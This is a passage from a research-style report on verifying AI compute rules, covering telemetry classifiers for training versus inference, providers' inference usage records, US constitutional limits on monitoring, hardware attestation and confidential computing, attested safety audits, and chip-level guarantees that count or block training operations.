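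In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to be recognisable because they would occupy tens of thousands of chips, keep them busy at a fairly constant level, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, has to exchange data with its users all day.

Numerical precision is an unreliable sign of whether a chip is being used for training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with only 8-bit numbers. A more direct sign would be whether the weights in the chip's memory keep changing, since only training changes them. The same report estimates that a way to monitor this would take up to three years to develop.

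Heim and colleagues suggest how a provider could use these signs. It would list the hardware combinations it offers that could efficiently train a frontier model, which may be few. It would run known workloads on them, record the readings, and use these either to set simple thresholds or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort workloads into categories. Customers who rent such hardware would declare how they intend to use it. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's output and investigate if the two did not match or the classification was uncertain.

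### How accurate the classifiers are

Heim and colleagues cite research in which classifiers told ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 workloads from an MIT computing cluster. Heim and colleagues doubt that classifiers would do as well on a commercial cloud, because researchers mostly ran the MIT workloads themselves, on few kinds of hardware and with standard software. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

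In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether training can be distinguished from other computing work. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and the other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they recorded nine basic readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. Collecting these readings does not noticeably slow the chip or reveal the customer's code, weights or data.

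The classifier processed 30 seconds of readings at a time. Rahman and Tajdari tested it only on runs that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising a particular run. It was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training periods and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

A provider that monitors constantly would classify 2,880 periods of 30 seconds per chip each day. At that second error rate, a chip that did only inference would trigger about 88 false alarms a day if the errors were evenly spread. The provider would have to combine results from many periods and many chips before it questioned a customer. It can also make the classifier more cautious, but the classifier would then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer fewer false alarms and regulators to prefer fewer missed runs.

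Nearly half of the training runs in the study were deliberately disguised as something else. The classifier correctly identified every undisguised run when it had been trained on data from the same chip models, and its accuracy averaged 95.2% on most kinds of disguise that were not in its training data. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, whose designers had studied how an earlier version of the classifier worked. A provider that relies on a classifier therefore has to keep its details secret and update it regularly, but secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to test.

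The largest machines in the study had eight chips, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Detection may work even better at that scale, because disguised training was easier to catch on several chips than on one, with at least 99.6% detected. The study assumes that nobody has tampered with the readings, which is reasonable when a provider monitors a customer who controls only the software, but much less so when the provider is running its own models.

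Collecting more detailed readings can slow the workload. Rahman and Tajdari's WAVE system distinguishes families of inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but makes the work take at least 13 times as long. Outsiders can also measure power with their own sensors. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo, 2026) reports 97% accuracy on a single H200, and Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in a simulated data centre.

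*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that readings from training and inference may be harder to tell apart as the two become more alike. Reinforcement learning already combines them, because the model generates large numbers of answers before the software adjusts its weights. PPC Land reports that the European Commission counts the generation of synthetic training data towards a model's training compute, although a model produces that data by inference. A provider that subtracted everything its classifier labelled as inference could therefore underestimate the model's training compute.

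### What companies record about each request

Companies that offer models over the internet keep much finer records of inference. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon documented in May 2026. All four count tokens because they charge by them. They also account for reasoning tokens, which the model generates while working towards an answer, and for cached material, which it processed for an earlier request.

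| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic usage | Input and output tokens | Requests and tokens per minute and per day | Usage data with each response | The model developer's counts and Amazon's billing data |
| Reasoning and caching | Separate counts for each | Reasoning tokens; caching with stated time limits | Cache operations; a setting for the amount of reasoning | The model developer's figures |
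| Location | US or global | No standard record; eligible customers can choose a region for a project | Depends on the regional address the customer uses | Logs for each region |
| Account and logs | Identity documents in some circumstances | Audit logs; abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default | Audit logs; abuse monitoring with 60-day and 90-day tiers | Customer identity and audit logs |

The location shows where a request entered the system and where the company routed it, but not which chip processed it. OpenAI can also let approved customers keep their content out of its monitoring logs. None of the four reports how much energy a single request uses, though data centres already measure the power of individual chips.

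Cloud providers do not always have token counts. If a developer rents chips and runs its own chatbot on them, the developer has the token counts, and the provider sees only chip activity and network traffic. Amazon and Google have both kinds of data when customers use a model through their own services, Bedrock and Vertex AI. A rule that requires reports on tokens therefore has to apply to whoever runs the model, who may not own the hardware.

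### Why counting does not reveal harm

A thousand tokens of medical advice and a thousand tokens of fraudulent emails look the same in a usage record. Volume can also be misleading, since a company that translates its entire archive of manuals may use billions of tokens, while a criminal may need one short answer. Even reading the text does not always show whether a use is harmful, because a program that searches a network for weaknesses may be for the network's owner or for an intruder.

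*Beyond Training* describes one way to learn slightly more without reading requests. Many large models consist partly of "experts", groups of weights that each handle only some of the tokens. A log of which experts a request activates could indicate whether the model was writing code, recalling facts or working through a problem. None of the four companies makes such logs available. Even if they did, the logs would show only the type of task, not its purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question whether a provider's data could reveal that an inference workload involved malicious cyberactivity.

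Counts are more useful for measuring scale. Heim and colleagues point out that the compute spent on inference reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Under the rule "no wide deployment before a safety test", a provider could tell from usage records that a deployment had become wide.

### The privacy objection

Because usage figures reveal so little, a government might ask providers to inspect the computing work itself. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, that such inspection would raise constitutional problems in the US that reporting usage figures mostly avoids.

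The Fourth Amendment protects against unreasonable searches by the government. Under the "third-party doctrine", this protection generally doesn't cover information that someone voluntarily gives to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the phone numbers a person had dialled, which the phone company recorded for its own business. The Court distinguished these numbers from what the callers said. Lu compares usage logs and the amount of compute a customer bought to the dialled numbers, and encrypted training data to the conversation.

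The case for protecting the data is stronger because customers take deliberate steps to hide it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even while chips process it. But Lu acknowledges that courts had not settled whether encryption creates a right to privacy in cloud data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that it cannot, because encrypting a text resembles translating it into another language, which the Fourth Amendment did not historically protect. Lu cites the reply that encryption differs from translation because anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a well-made key.

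The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it also matters why a provider searches its customers' data. A cloud company that investigates breaches of its own terms of service is probably acting for itself. If a law orders it to search the data in ways it never did before, courts may treat it as an agent of the government. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's draft rule of January 2024 would have avoided this, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but did not require them to look for others.

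Lu's second argument concerns the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. Courts usually accept a requirement to disclose commercial information that is factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. A report that a customer used 10,000 chips for 300 days would probably qualify, but a report that the customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because that is a judgement the provider may be unable to make with any certainty. The draft rule covered models with such capabilities but did not explain how to identify them.

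Lu argues that an order to write software that breaks a provider's own encryption would be even harder to defend, because it would force the company to contradict its public promises about privacy. This is the least settled part of the argument, since courts disagree about where to draw the line between code that expresses ideas and code that merely performs a function. Apple fought an order to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone in 2016, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved the question.

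A later decision, *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), strengthens Lu's case on content and makes the legal position of usage records slightly less certain. The U.S. Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location history from Google. It compared that history to emails and documents, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on a company's servers. The law firm WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) notes that *Smith* remains good law but that the third-party doctrine covers less and less digital information. A company's bill for 10,000 chips is still much more like a list of dialled numbers than a diary, but a log of every request one person sends to a chatbot is closer to a diary, even if it contains only times and token counts.

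### Keeping reports narrow

Lu proposes limiting reports to objective usage figures and transaction records. For the 300-day rental, a report could give the customer's name, the number and type of chips, the dates, the declared purpose and an estimate of 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.28 × 10^26 operations. It would contain no training data, weights or conversations, and the provider would not have to judge whether the model was dangerous. A regulator could then question the developer directly. Leaving out detailed technical readings also protects privacy, since Heim and colleagues warn that these can sometimes expose details of a customer's data.

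This removes much of the constitutional difficulty, at least for large training runs by companies. It also gives the regulator less information, and Lu accepts that the figures easiest to collect may not be the best indicators of risk. Lu, like Heim and colleagues, sees a possible solution in hardware that could confirm one specific fact about a workload, such as whether the developer ran a required test, while hiding everything else from the provider.

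## How hardware attests to what it ran

Attestation already lets hardware confirm which software a machine loaded. The chip signs a statement identifying the software, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on the provider's or the customer's word. Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates a computation from the machine's owner and encrypts its memory. Companies sell the combination as confidential computing, mostly to customers who want to keep data and models secret from the cloud company. Few people have yet used it to check compliance with a rule about AI.

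### From a key in the chip to a decision

Attestation follows the same sequence in most products:

1. Fixed key. The manufacturer builds a private signing key into each chip. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that no software on the machine ever has access to this key. The manufacturer vouches for the matching public key, which lets a verifier recognise the signature of a genuine chip.
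2. Measurement. As each piece of software loads, the machine computes its hash and combines it with a running value.
3. Challenge. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. The reply must contain this number, which proves that the reply is new.
4. Report. The chip signs the running value, the random number and details such as whether its confidential mode is on. In an AI server, the main processor and the AI chips each produce a report.
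5. Comparison. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. Release or refusal. If everything matches, the verifier releases a secret that the workload needs, usually a decryption key. Otherwise it withholds the secret.

The running value in step 2 follows a simple formula:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next piece of software)

The final value therefore depends on every piece of software and the order in which the pieces loaded. If someone changes one line of the first program, every later value changes, so the verifier needs to compare only the last one.

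Measurement alone doesn't stop anything from running. A related feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with an approved operating system and approved firmware (the basic programs that control the hardware). Baker and colleagues note that the chip's manufacturer usually decides what is approved, though it may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier.

### Unlocking a model for one approved build

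Suppose a tester has approved a model only for use with build 12 of its serving software, because that build has a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. The developer wants to run the model on a cloud company's machines. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a procedure that fits this case.

The developer encrypts the weights and gives the cloud company the encrypted file. It gives the decryption key to a separate key server, with a policy that the key may be released only to a genuine chip running build 12 in confidential mode. The cloud company then starts build 12 in a TEE. A small program inside the TEE requests the key, collects signed reports from the main processor and the AI chips, and sends them to the key server. The key server passes the reports to an attestation service, which compares them with the approved values and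 may ask Nvidia or Intel to check the parts that concern their own hardware. If the reports pass, the key server sends the key into the TEE, where the program decrypts the weights in protected memory so that the cloud company never sees them unencrypted.

If the cloud company loads build 13, which lacks the filter, the measurement no longer matches, so the key server withholds the key and the encrypted file can't be decrypted. The same would happen if build 13 only corrected a spelling mistake, so the tester has to approve every update or decide in advance which parts of the program may change.

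The weights need a separate check because they arrive after the software has started, so the first measurement doesn't cover them. Build 12 can hash the decrypted weights and stop unless the hash matches the one the tester signed. This links the running model to the tested one, as a safety-test rule requires, without showing the weights to the provider.

In this commercial arrangement, the developer sets the conditions. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* makes the model's owner responsible for building the approved software and writing the release policy, while the cloud company sets up and starts the machines. This protects the developer from the cloud company, but it doesn't bind the developer, who still has an unencrypted copy of the weights and can write a new policy at any time. To enforce the rule, the provider would have to demand an attestation before starting any large inference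 workload and compare it with a list that the tester controls. Under confidential computing, the provider can still refuse to start a workload or shut it down, because it operates the machines.

A valid report would then establish that a genuine chip loaded build 12 after the verifier sent its challenge, but not that build 12 is safe. Nvidia lists flaws in the application among the risks that its design does not cover. The report would also reveal nothing about other machines, so it would look the same if the developer also ran the model without the filter in another data centre.

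Attestation normally happens once, when the workload starts, so it doesn't delay users' requests. But if a service runs for months, a verifier also needs some assurance that the approved software is still there. Baker and colleagues suggest repeating the challenge at random times, or installing system software that nobody can later switch off.

### Which products offer it

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data-centre chips since the H100, and these chips work with TEEs in Intel or AMD main processors. According to *Beyond Training*, Google rents out confidential virtual machines (software-defined computers whose memory the host cannot read) and runs its own attestation service. Amazon offers a TEE called Nitro Enclaves, which covers main processors but not AI chips.

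Nvidia also markets confidential computing to companies that want to run somebody else's model on their own premises. It points out that a model owner who sells access over the internet sees the customer's data, while one who hands over the weights gives away the model. The technology is meant to protect both the data and the model.

Other AI chips have less support for confidential computing. The newsletter article *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reports that Google's AI chips, called TPUs, do not yet support it. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI has arranged to add chips from AMD and Broadcom. A verifier who could read only Nvidia's attestations would therefore miss some of these developers' training and deployment.

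People who use a model over the internet rarely get an attestation. Ansari found in *Beyond Training* that Google and Amazon did not expose TEEs through their main services for running models, even though both sell the technology. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document confidential inference. Users of these services therefore have no signed evidence of which model produced an answer. Ansari concludes that companies' product decisions "rather than missing technology" are holding attestation back, and expects that the companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years.

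Ansari is less confident that attestation would work well against somebody determined to break the rules. Ansari considers four kinds of adversary, such as developers and users, at three levels of capability. Attestation is relevant to nine of these twelve combinations, and Ansari rates it adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one.

### What it costs in speed

Encryption takes time, and a provider is unlikely to accept attestation for every workload if that means losing a third of its capacity. Published measurements vary widely. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested inference on the H100. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) used the same chip but kept loading different models onto it. Results for the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200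 and B300, come from Nvidia itself, from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), and from two companies that sell confidential computing, Tinfoil (2026) and Phala Network (Yin and Wang, 2026).

| Measured by | Chip | Work | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Inference, most typical requests | Less than 7% overhead |
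| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | Inference, often switching models | Ordinary mode did 45–70% more work |
| Nvidia | B300 | Inference | 1–7.5% less work done |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, well-configured software | About 1–3% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Inference, standard software | 30–40% less |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Inference | 13–27% less |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training with 16-bit numbers | Each step took about 11–13% longer |
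| Tinfoil | Blackwell | Training | Throughput affected by 18–32% |

Calculations inside the chip barely slow down. Yin and Wang measured the basic operation of AI models, multiplying large tables of numbers, at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay occurs when data or instructions enter or leave the chip, because the machine has to encrypt them on one side and decrypt them on the other.

Asad and Grunseid traced the cost of inference to individual instructions. Sending one instruction from the main processor to a B200 normally takes 3.45 microseconds. In confidential mode it takes 15.7, which is 12.25 more. One widely used program sends about 185 instructions for each step, in which the model generates one token for every user it is serving at that moment:

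185 × 12.25 ≈ 2,270 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

With eight simultaneous requests, the measured time per step rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this increase by sending the instructions in one bundle. In an artificial test, bundling reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

This explains much of the disagreement in the table. The high figures for inference come largely from software written before confidential computing mattered, and Asad and Grunseid reduced the performance loss on a single chip to below 1% after modifying theirs. Switching between models is still slow because each model's weights must cross the encrypted connection again. Model size also matters. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly constant gap in throughput, but the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer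 simultaneous requests in confidential mode.

Confidential mode also disables detailed profiling of the chip's work, because the profiler could leak protected data. When a workload produces attestations, the provider may therefore lack some of the finer readings that would help classify it.

### Training on many chips

Confidential mode slows training more than inference, because chips constantly exchange results during training. When Asad and Grunseid trained a model with 41 billion parameters on eight B200s, a step took 15.8 seconds in confidential mode and 13.95 seconds without it, a difference of 13%. They attribute the entire difference to encrypting the traffic between chips. With 8-bit numbers, the difference grew to 24%, because the calculations became faster while the traffic did not.

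On a long run, these slowdowns can add weeks or months. In the earlier example, 10,000 H200s needed 292 days to reach 10^26 operations. They would need about 330 days if each step took 13% longer, and about 429 days if throughput fell by 32%, the top of Tinfoil's range. These figures assume that results from small machines carry over to a large cluster, which is doubtful.

Support for confidential computing across several chips is recent. An earlier release of Nvidia's software allowed only one B200 in each confidential virtual machine. By July 2026 the company supported up to eight B200s or B300s with encrypted links between them. Its next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a cabinet with 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Nvidia says confidential computing extends across all of it, and VentureBeat describes it as the first product to cover a whole cabinet. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*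 also advertises "Confidential Bare Metal" to frontier developers. "Bare metal" normally means that a customer rents entire machines, with no virtual machines in between.

Even with 72 chips per cabinet, a run on 10,000 chips would need 139 cabinets, and the verifier would have to establish that all of them belonged to the same approved workload. Attesting dozens of chips and switches as one system is a challenge, according to the programme entry for a talk on Nvidia's solution for several machines at CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing. On the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid tested, confidential mode blocked direct transfers between AI chips in different machines, so data had to go through the main processors. A new industry standard for connecting devices to TEEs could remove this detour, but the hardware and drivers were not yet available for their system. Asad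 and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines.

### Running a safety test inside a TEE

Safety tests need far fewer chips, and they raise a problem of trust that TEEs are well suited to solve. The developer doesn't want to give its weights to the tester, and the tester doesn't want to give its questions to the developer, who could train the model to pass them. With a TEE, both can inspect the program that will run the test, then load their material in encrypted form. Only the result comes out. If that result is a single "pass" or "fail", the developer also knows that the test cannot have extracted much about the model. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

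Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that also carries the test result through to the user. It works in three stages:

- Preparation. The developer can have a TEE produce a compressed version of the model. The TEE signs a statement that links the hash of the compressed version to the hash of the original.
- Audit. The developer loads the model, and the auditor loads the test program and questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, program and questions. It publishes the statement in a public log.
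- Use. The developer loads the model into a TEE that serves users. The TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the user's question, the model and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues compressed the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in an Amazon Nitro Enclave. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S, a mid-range AI chip.

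| | In the TEE | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | L40S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as the AI chip, an L40S. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but by their own prices that is the ratio between the ordinary processor and the AI chip. A test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58 in the TEE, compared with about 80 minutes and $1.20 on the L40S.

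Most of this cost comes from running a language model without an AI chip, and the amount is small for a company that trains frontier models. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version using AI chips with confidential computing to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Later measurements on Blackwell suggest the overhead could be much lower.

Compression is a more serious weakness. The signed statement proves that the compressed model came from the original, but the two scored differently on general knowledge. A developer that tests the compressed version and deploys the original is therefore relying on the two being similar. A model that fits on the newer chips wouldn't need to be compressed.

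### Certificates for every workload

An attested test covers only the models that a developer chooses to submit. Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates to show whether a data centre also ran something else. The chips would sign a record of every workload, stating for example that they produced a given model from given code and data, or a given answer from a given model and prompt. An open-source version exists, but it does much less than the full proposal.

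Under the proposal, the customer labels each workload as training or inference and declares where in memory the weights and data will be. As the workload runs, system software checks the declaration against the code and data. It then checks whether the workload meets the rule's requirements, such as having passed a safety test. The software can make these checks itself or sign a log that the verifier examines later in a TEE or on separate trusted machines. Secure boot, which keeps this software in place, is essential, but the secrecy that confidential computing adds is optional.

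The verifier must also check that the developer has handed over every certificate. A protected counter in the chip can record how many were issued, so if it stands at 41 and the developer hands over 40, one is missing. The verifier can also compare the computing time on the certificates with the total the chips could provide. Suppose 10,000 chips run constantly for 30 days, which provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the certificates account for 6.9 million, the verifier can ask about the remaining 300,000, which is enough to occupy 1,000 chips for 12 and a half days. This comparison only works if the verifier knows how many chips there are, so it still has to search for hidden data centres.

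The hard part is confirming that the declared weights and data are the real ones, because a program can store and label its data in many ways. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Ansari's *Beyond Training* estimates that certificates for individual outputs are about five to ten years away and reports finding no company that offers them. The nearest product is a signature that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's intermediate reasoning so their own systems can later confirm that the reasoning is unaltered. An outsider can't use the signature to determine which weights produced the answer. Zero-knowledge proofs could show this without trusted hardware, but they are still far too slow for large models.

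### Trusting the manufacturer

Every method described so far relies on the company that made the chip. It creates the signing keys, supplies many of the approved values and often runs the service that compares them. If it vouched for a false key, or lost control of the keys it uses to vouch for chips, a verifier could accept a report from a machine that should not be trusted. Attestation makes a check independent of the provider only if the provider and the manufacturer are different companies. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, Amazon both designed the TEE and operated the data centre. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware so that people can choose which result to believe, but a failure in any one of those products would then expose the model and the audit questions.

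The problem is worse between rival countries. A Chinese inspector has little reason to trust a key from an American company, and an American inspector has little reason to trust one from Huawei. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips, scan them layer by layer and compare them with the published design. They would also need to check the design itself for hidden functions. This would be slow and expensive, and manufacturers would have to disclose closely guarded information.

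Chips from a trusted manufacturer can still have flaws. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. Manufacturers can correct many flaws with new firmware, and because attestation measures the firmware, a verifier can refuse machines that still run the old version. A flaw in the circuits themselves may be permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

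Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken the guarantees of current products. Intel and AMD have replied that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. That answer is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server and trusts the cloud company to guard the building, but much less reassuring for a verifier that suspects that company. Baker and colleagues suggest watching the machines with cameras that reveal tampering, and think that current security features might be good enough. But they expect that, without a major effort, the features in AI chips will have unfixable flaws, so they also propose putting the checks on separate devices outside the chip.

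## Chips designed to refuse work that breaks a rule

An attestation shows a verifier what software a machine loaded, but someone then has to decide whether the work may continue. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) would move that decision into the hardware. A second, smaller processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work against a rule and could stop any work that broke it.

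David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original idea of chips that would enforce internationally agreed rules entirely by themselves, so no authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report Dalrymple co-wrote for the British research funder ARIA, concluded that this was probably infeasible for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent. The report's broader proposal uses the same hardware either to enforce rules or only to produce evidence.

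### The processor, the enclosure and the updates

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything the chip communicates with, so it can read the data and instructions going in and out. It can also hold traffic back, whereas a tap on a network cable only copies it. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to add a guarantee processor, because all traffic to other machines passes through the card and data centres can already swap in another manufacturer's. The processor can be small. Ideally, it could recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. Its design would be public so that outsiders could audit it.

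The guarantee processor would also encrypt whatever leaves the AI chip, so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100, which exchanges up to 900 billion bytes per second with neighbouring chips, at about 75 operations per byte:

(900 × 10^9 × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4% of the chip's computing power

Dedicated circuits could block work that breaks a rule. Petrie and Aarne guess that the extra cost would start to be a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, or at 5% if regulations required the system.

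The secure enclosure surrounds both processors. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive one detects the intrusion, for example through a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and erases the secret keys or permanently disables the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a B200. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they cannot say at what cost per chip.

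The third part is the update process. Rules about AI will need to change, so the guarantee processor accepts new software, but only if the parties named in its current software have digitally signed it.

### A training limit, from instruction to refusal

Suppose the rule is that no training run may exceed 10^26 operations. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to count operations across many chips, which would work like this:

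1. Before the run, the operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each guarantee processor gives itself a new session number and sets its count to zero.
2. The developer's software sends the chip an instruction, such as to multiply two tables of numbers. The guarantee processor adds the operations to its count.
3. When the chip sends a result to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log with a separate count for every chip that contributed.
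4. The receiving guarantee processor merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each chip.
5. If the next operation would take the total above 10^26, the guarantee processor blocks it.

In the earlier example, 10,000 H200s needed 292 days to reach 10^26 operations. Each chip would have contributed about 10^22 operations by day 292, when they would all stop. At about 28 bytes per chip, the log would take up 280 kilobytes. For a million chips, it would take up around 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange.

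The separate counts keep the same operations from being counted twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. With a single running total, B's 3,000, which already includes A's 2,000, would be added to A's 2,000 to give 5,000.

The count also has to cover data from outside, because a file that looks like ordinary training data might contain the results of an earlier run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for large files, or that the chips could accept them only after a delay. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 operations through successive runs.

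The method works only if the guarantee processor can reliably count its own chip's operations, whether from the chip's counters, its instructions or its power use. The method also counts all operations that contributed to a result, so enforcing a rule that applies only to training requires a way to recognise training, which Petrie and Aarne leave for later research.

### Receipts and refusals

The same log could support a rule without blocking any work. The guarantee processor would sign a receipt stating that training a model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact number or how the developer trained it. If the run went over the limit, the chips would keep running, but the developer would have no valid receipt. A government or supplier would then have to decide how to respond, perhaps by refusing to sell the developer more chips.

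Petrie and colleagues describe several arrangements between a receipt and a remote off-switch:

| Arrangement | What the chip does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Signs a statement about its work and blocks nothing | The owner, who can decline to hand it over |
| Binding commitment | Blocks work that breaks a rule the owner chose | Nobody, until the commitment expires |
| Ruleset | Blocks work that breaks a rule for all users | Whoever signs the updates |
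| Operating licence | Stops some or all work without a current licence | Whoever issues the licences |

Chips that issue receipts need less physical protection than chips that refuse work. If inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for receipts, because inspectors can stop trusting a chip that somebody has opened. A chip that has to keep refusing work after its owner no longer wants to follow the rule needs an enclosure that disables the chip before anyone can tamper with it.

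An operating licence works as an off-switch because the chip stops unless the licence is renewed. A stop signal would be easier to defeat, since the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each AI chip, each of which would check for a licence independently. A block generates a random number, and the authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance, which falls by one with every operation and starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. At zero, the block stops performing a simple task that the chip needs to work. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The licence controls who may use the chip, but the blocks do not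 examine the workload and could not tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

### Why blocking often adds little

Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that blocking violations adds little over only reporting them if only some data centres have the hardware. In that case, they write, enforcement "generally provides limited value compared to limited verification". Receipts already deter a developer who wants to avoid getting caught, and one who is willing to break the rule openly can move the work to chips without a guarantee processor.

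They still see a use for enforcement in three situations. First, a developer or state may want to promise not to exceed a limit for, say, the next six months, and chips that enforce the limit would make the promise credible because even their owner could not withdraw it. Second, chips could refuse to send a model's weights to any device outside an approved group, which would stop people from running or retraining the model without its safeguards. Third, if nearly all powerful chips had the hardware, a violator would have few alternatives. Smuggled chips would still refuse forbidden work, even if the person holding them did not care about sanctions.

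Even then, blocking has a disadvantage between rival states. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which two states have agreed to limit AI and each values the agreement at 1. The expected value of breaking it first is:

U × (1 − p) × w

The agreement is stable while U × (1 − p) × w is below 1. U is the value of winning an AI race relative to keeping the agreement, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the state that breaks the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as zero. If U is 1.5 and p is 10%, w has to be below 74%.

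Aarne and Petrie expect w to be lower with receipts than with chips that enforce the rules. When one state breaks an agreement based on receipts, the other can respond immediately by abandoning its own limits. If chips enforce the rules, a state that secretly finds a way around them gains a longer lead, because its rival's chips still refuse forbidden work. The exception would be if a few hours of forbidden computing could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie did not consider plausible at the time.

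The model's result depends heavily on U. With U at 2, w has to stay below 56% for the agreement to hold. With U above about 2.2, breaking the agreement is worthwhile even for a state with no head start, whose chance of winning is 50%. Aarne and Petrie put U between 2 and 10 for a state that values additional territory and resources in proportion to their size. By their figures, neither kind of chip would do much to hold such a state to an agreement unless the state thought the risk from a race was considerably higher than 10%.

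### Approving models instead of workloads

A simpler proposal, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, appeared on an internet forum in 2026. It would make GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) refuse to load a model without a certificate showing that the model met a safety standard. The proposal is aimed at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the monitoring that companies apply to models on their own servers. It compares the certificates to those that websites use to show that they encrypt visitors' data, and suggests adding the check to CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

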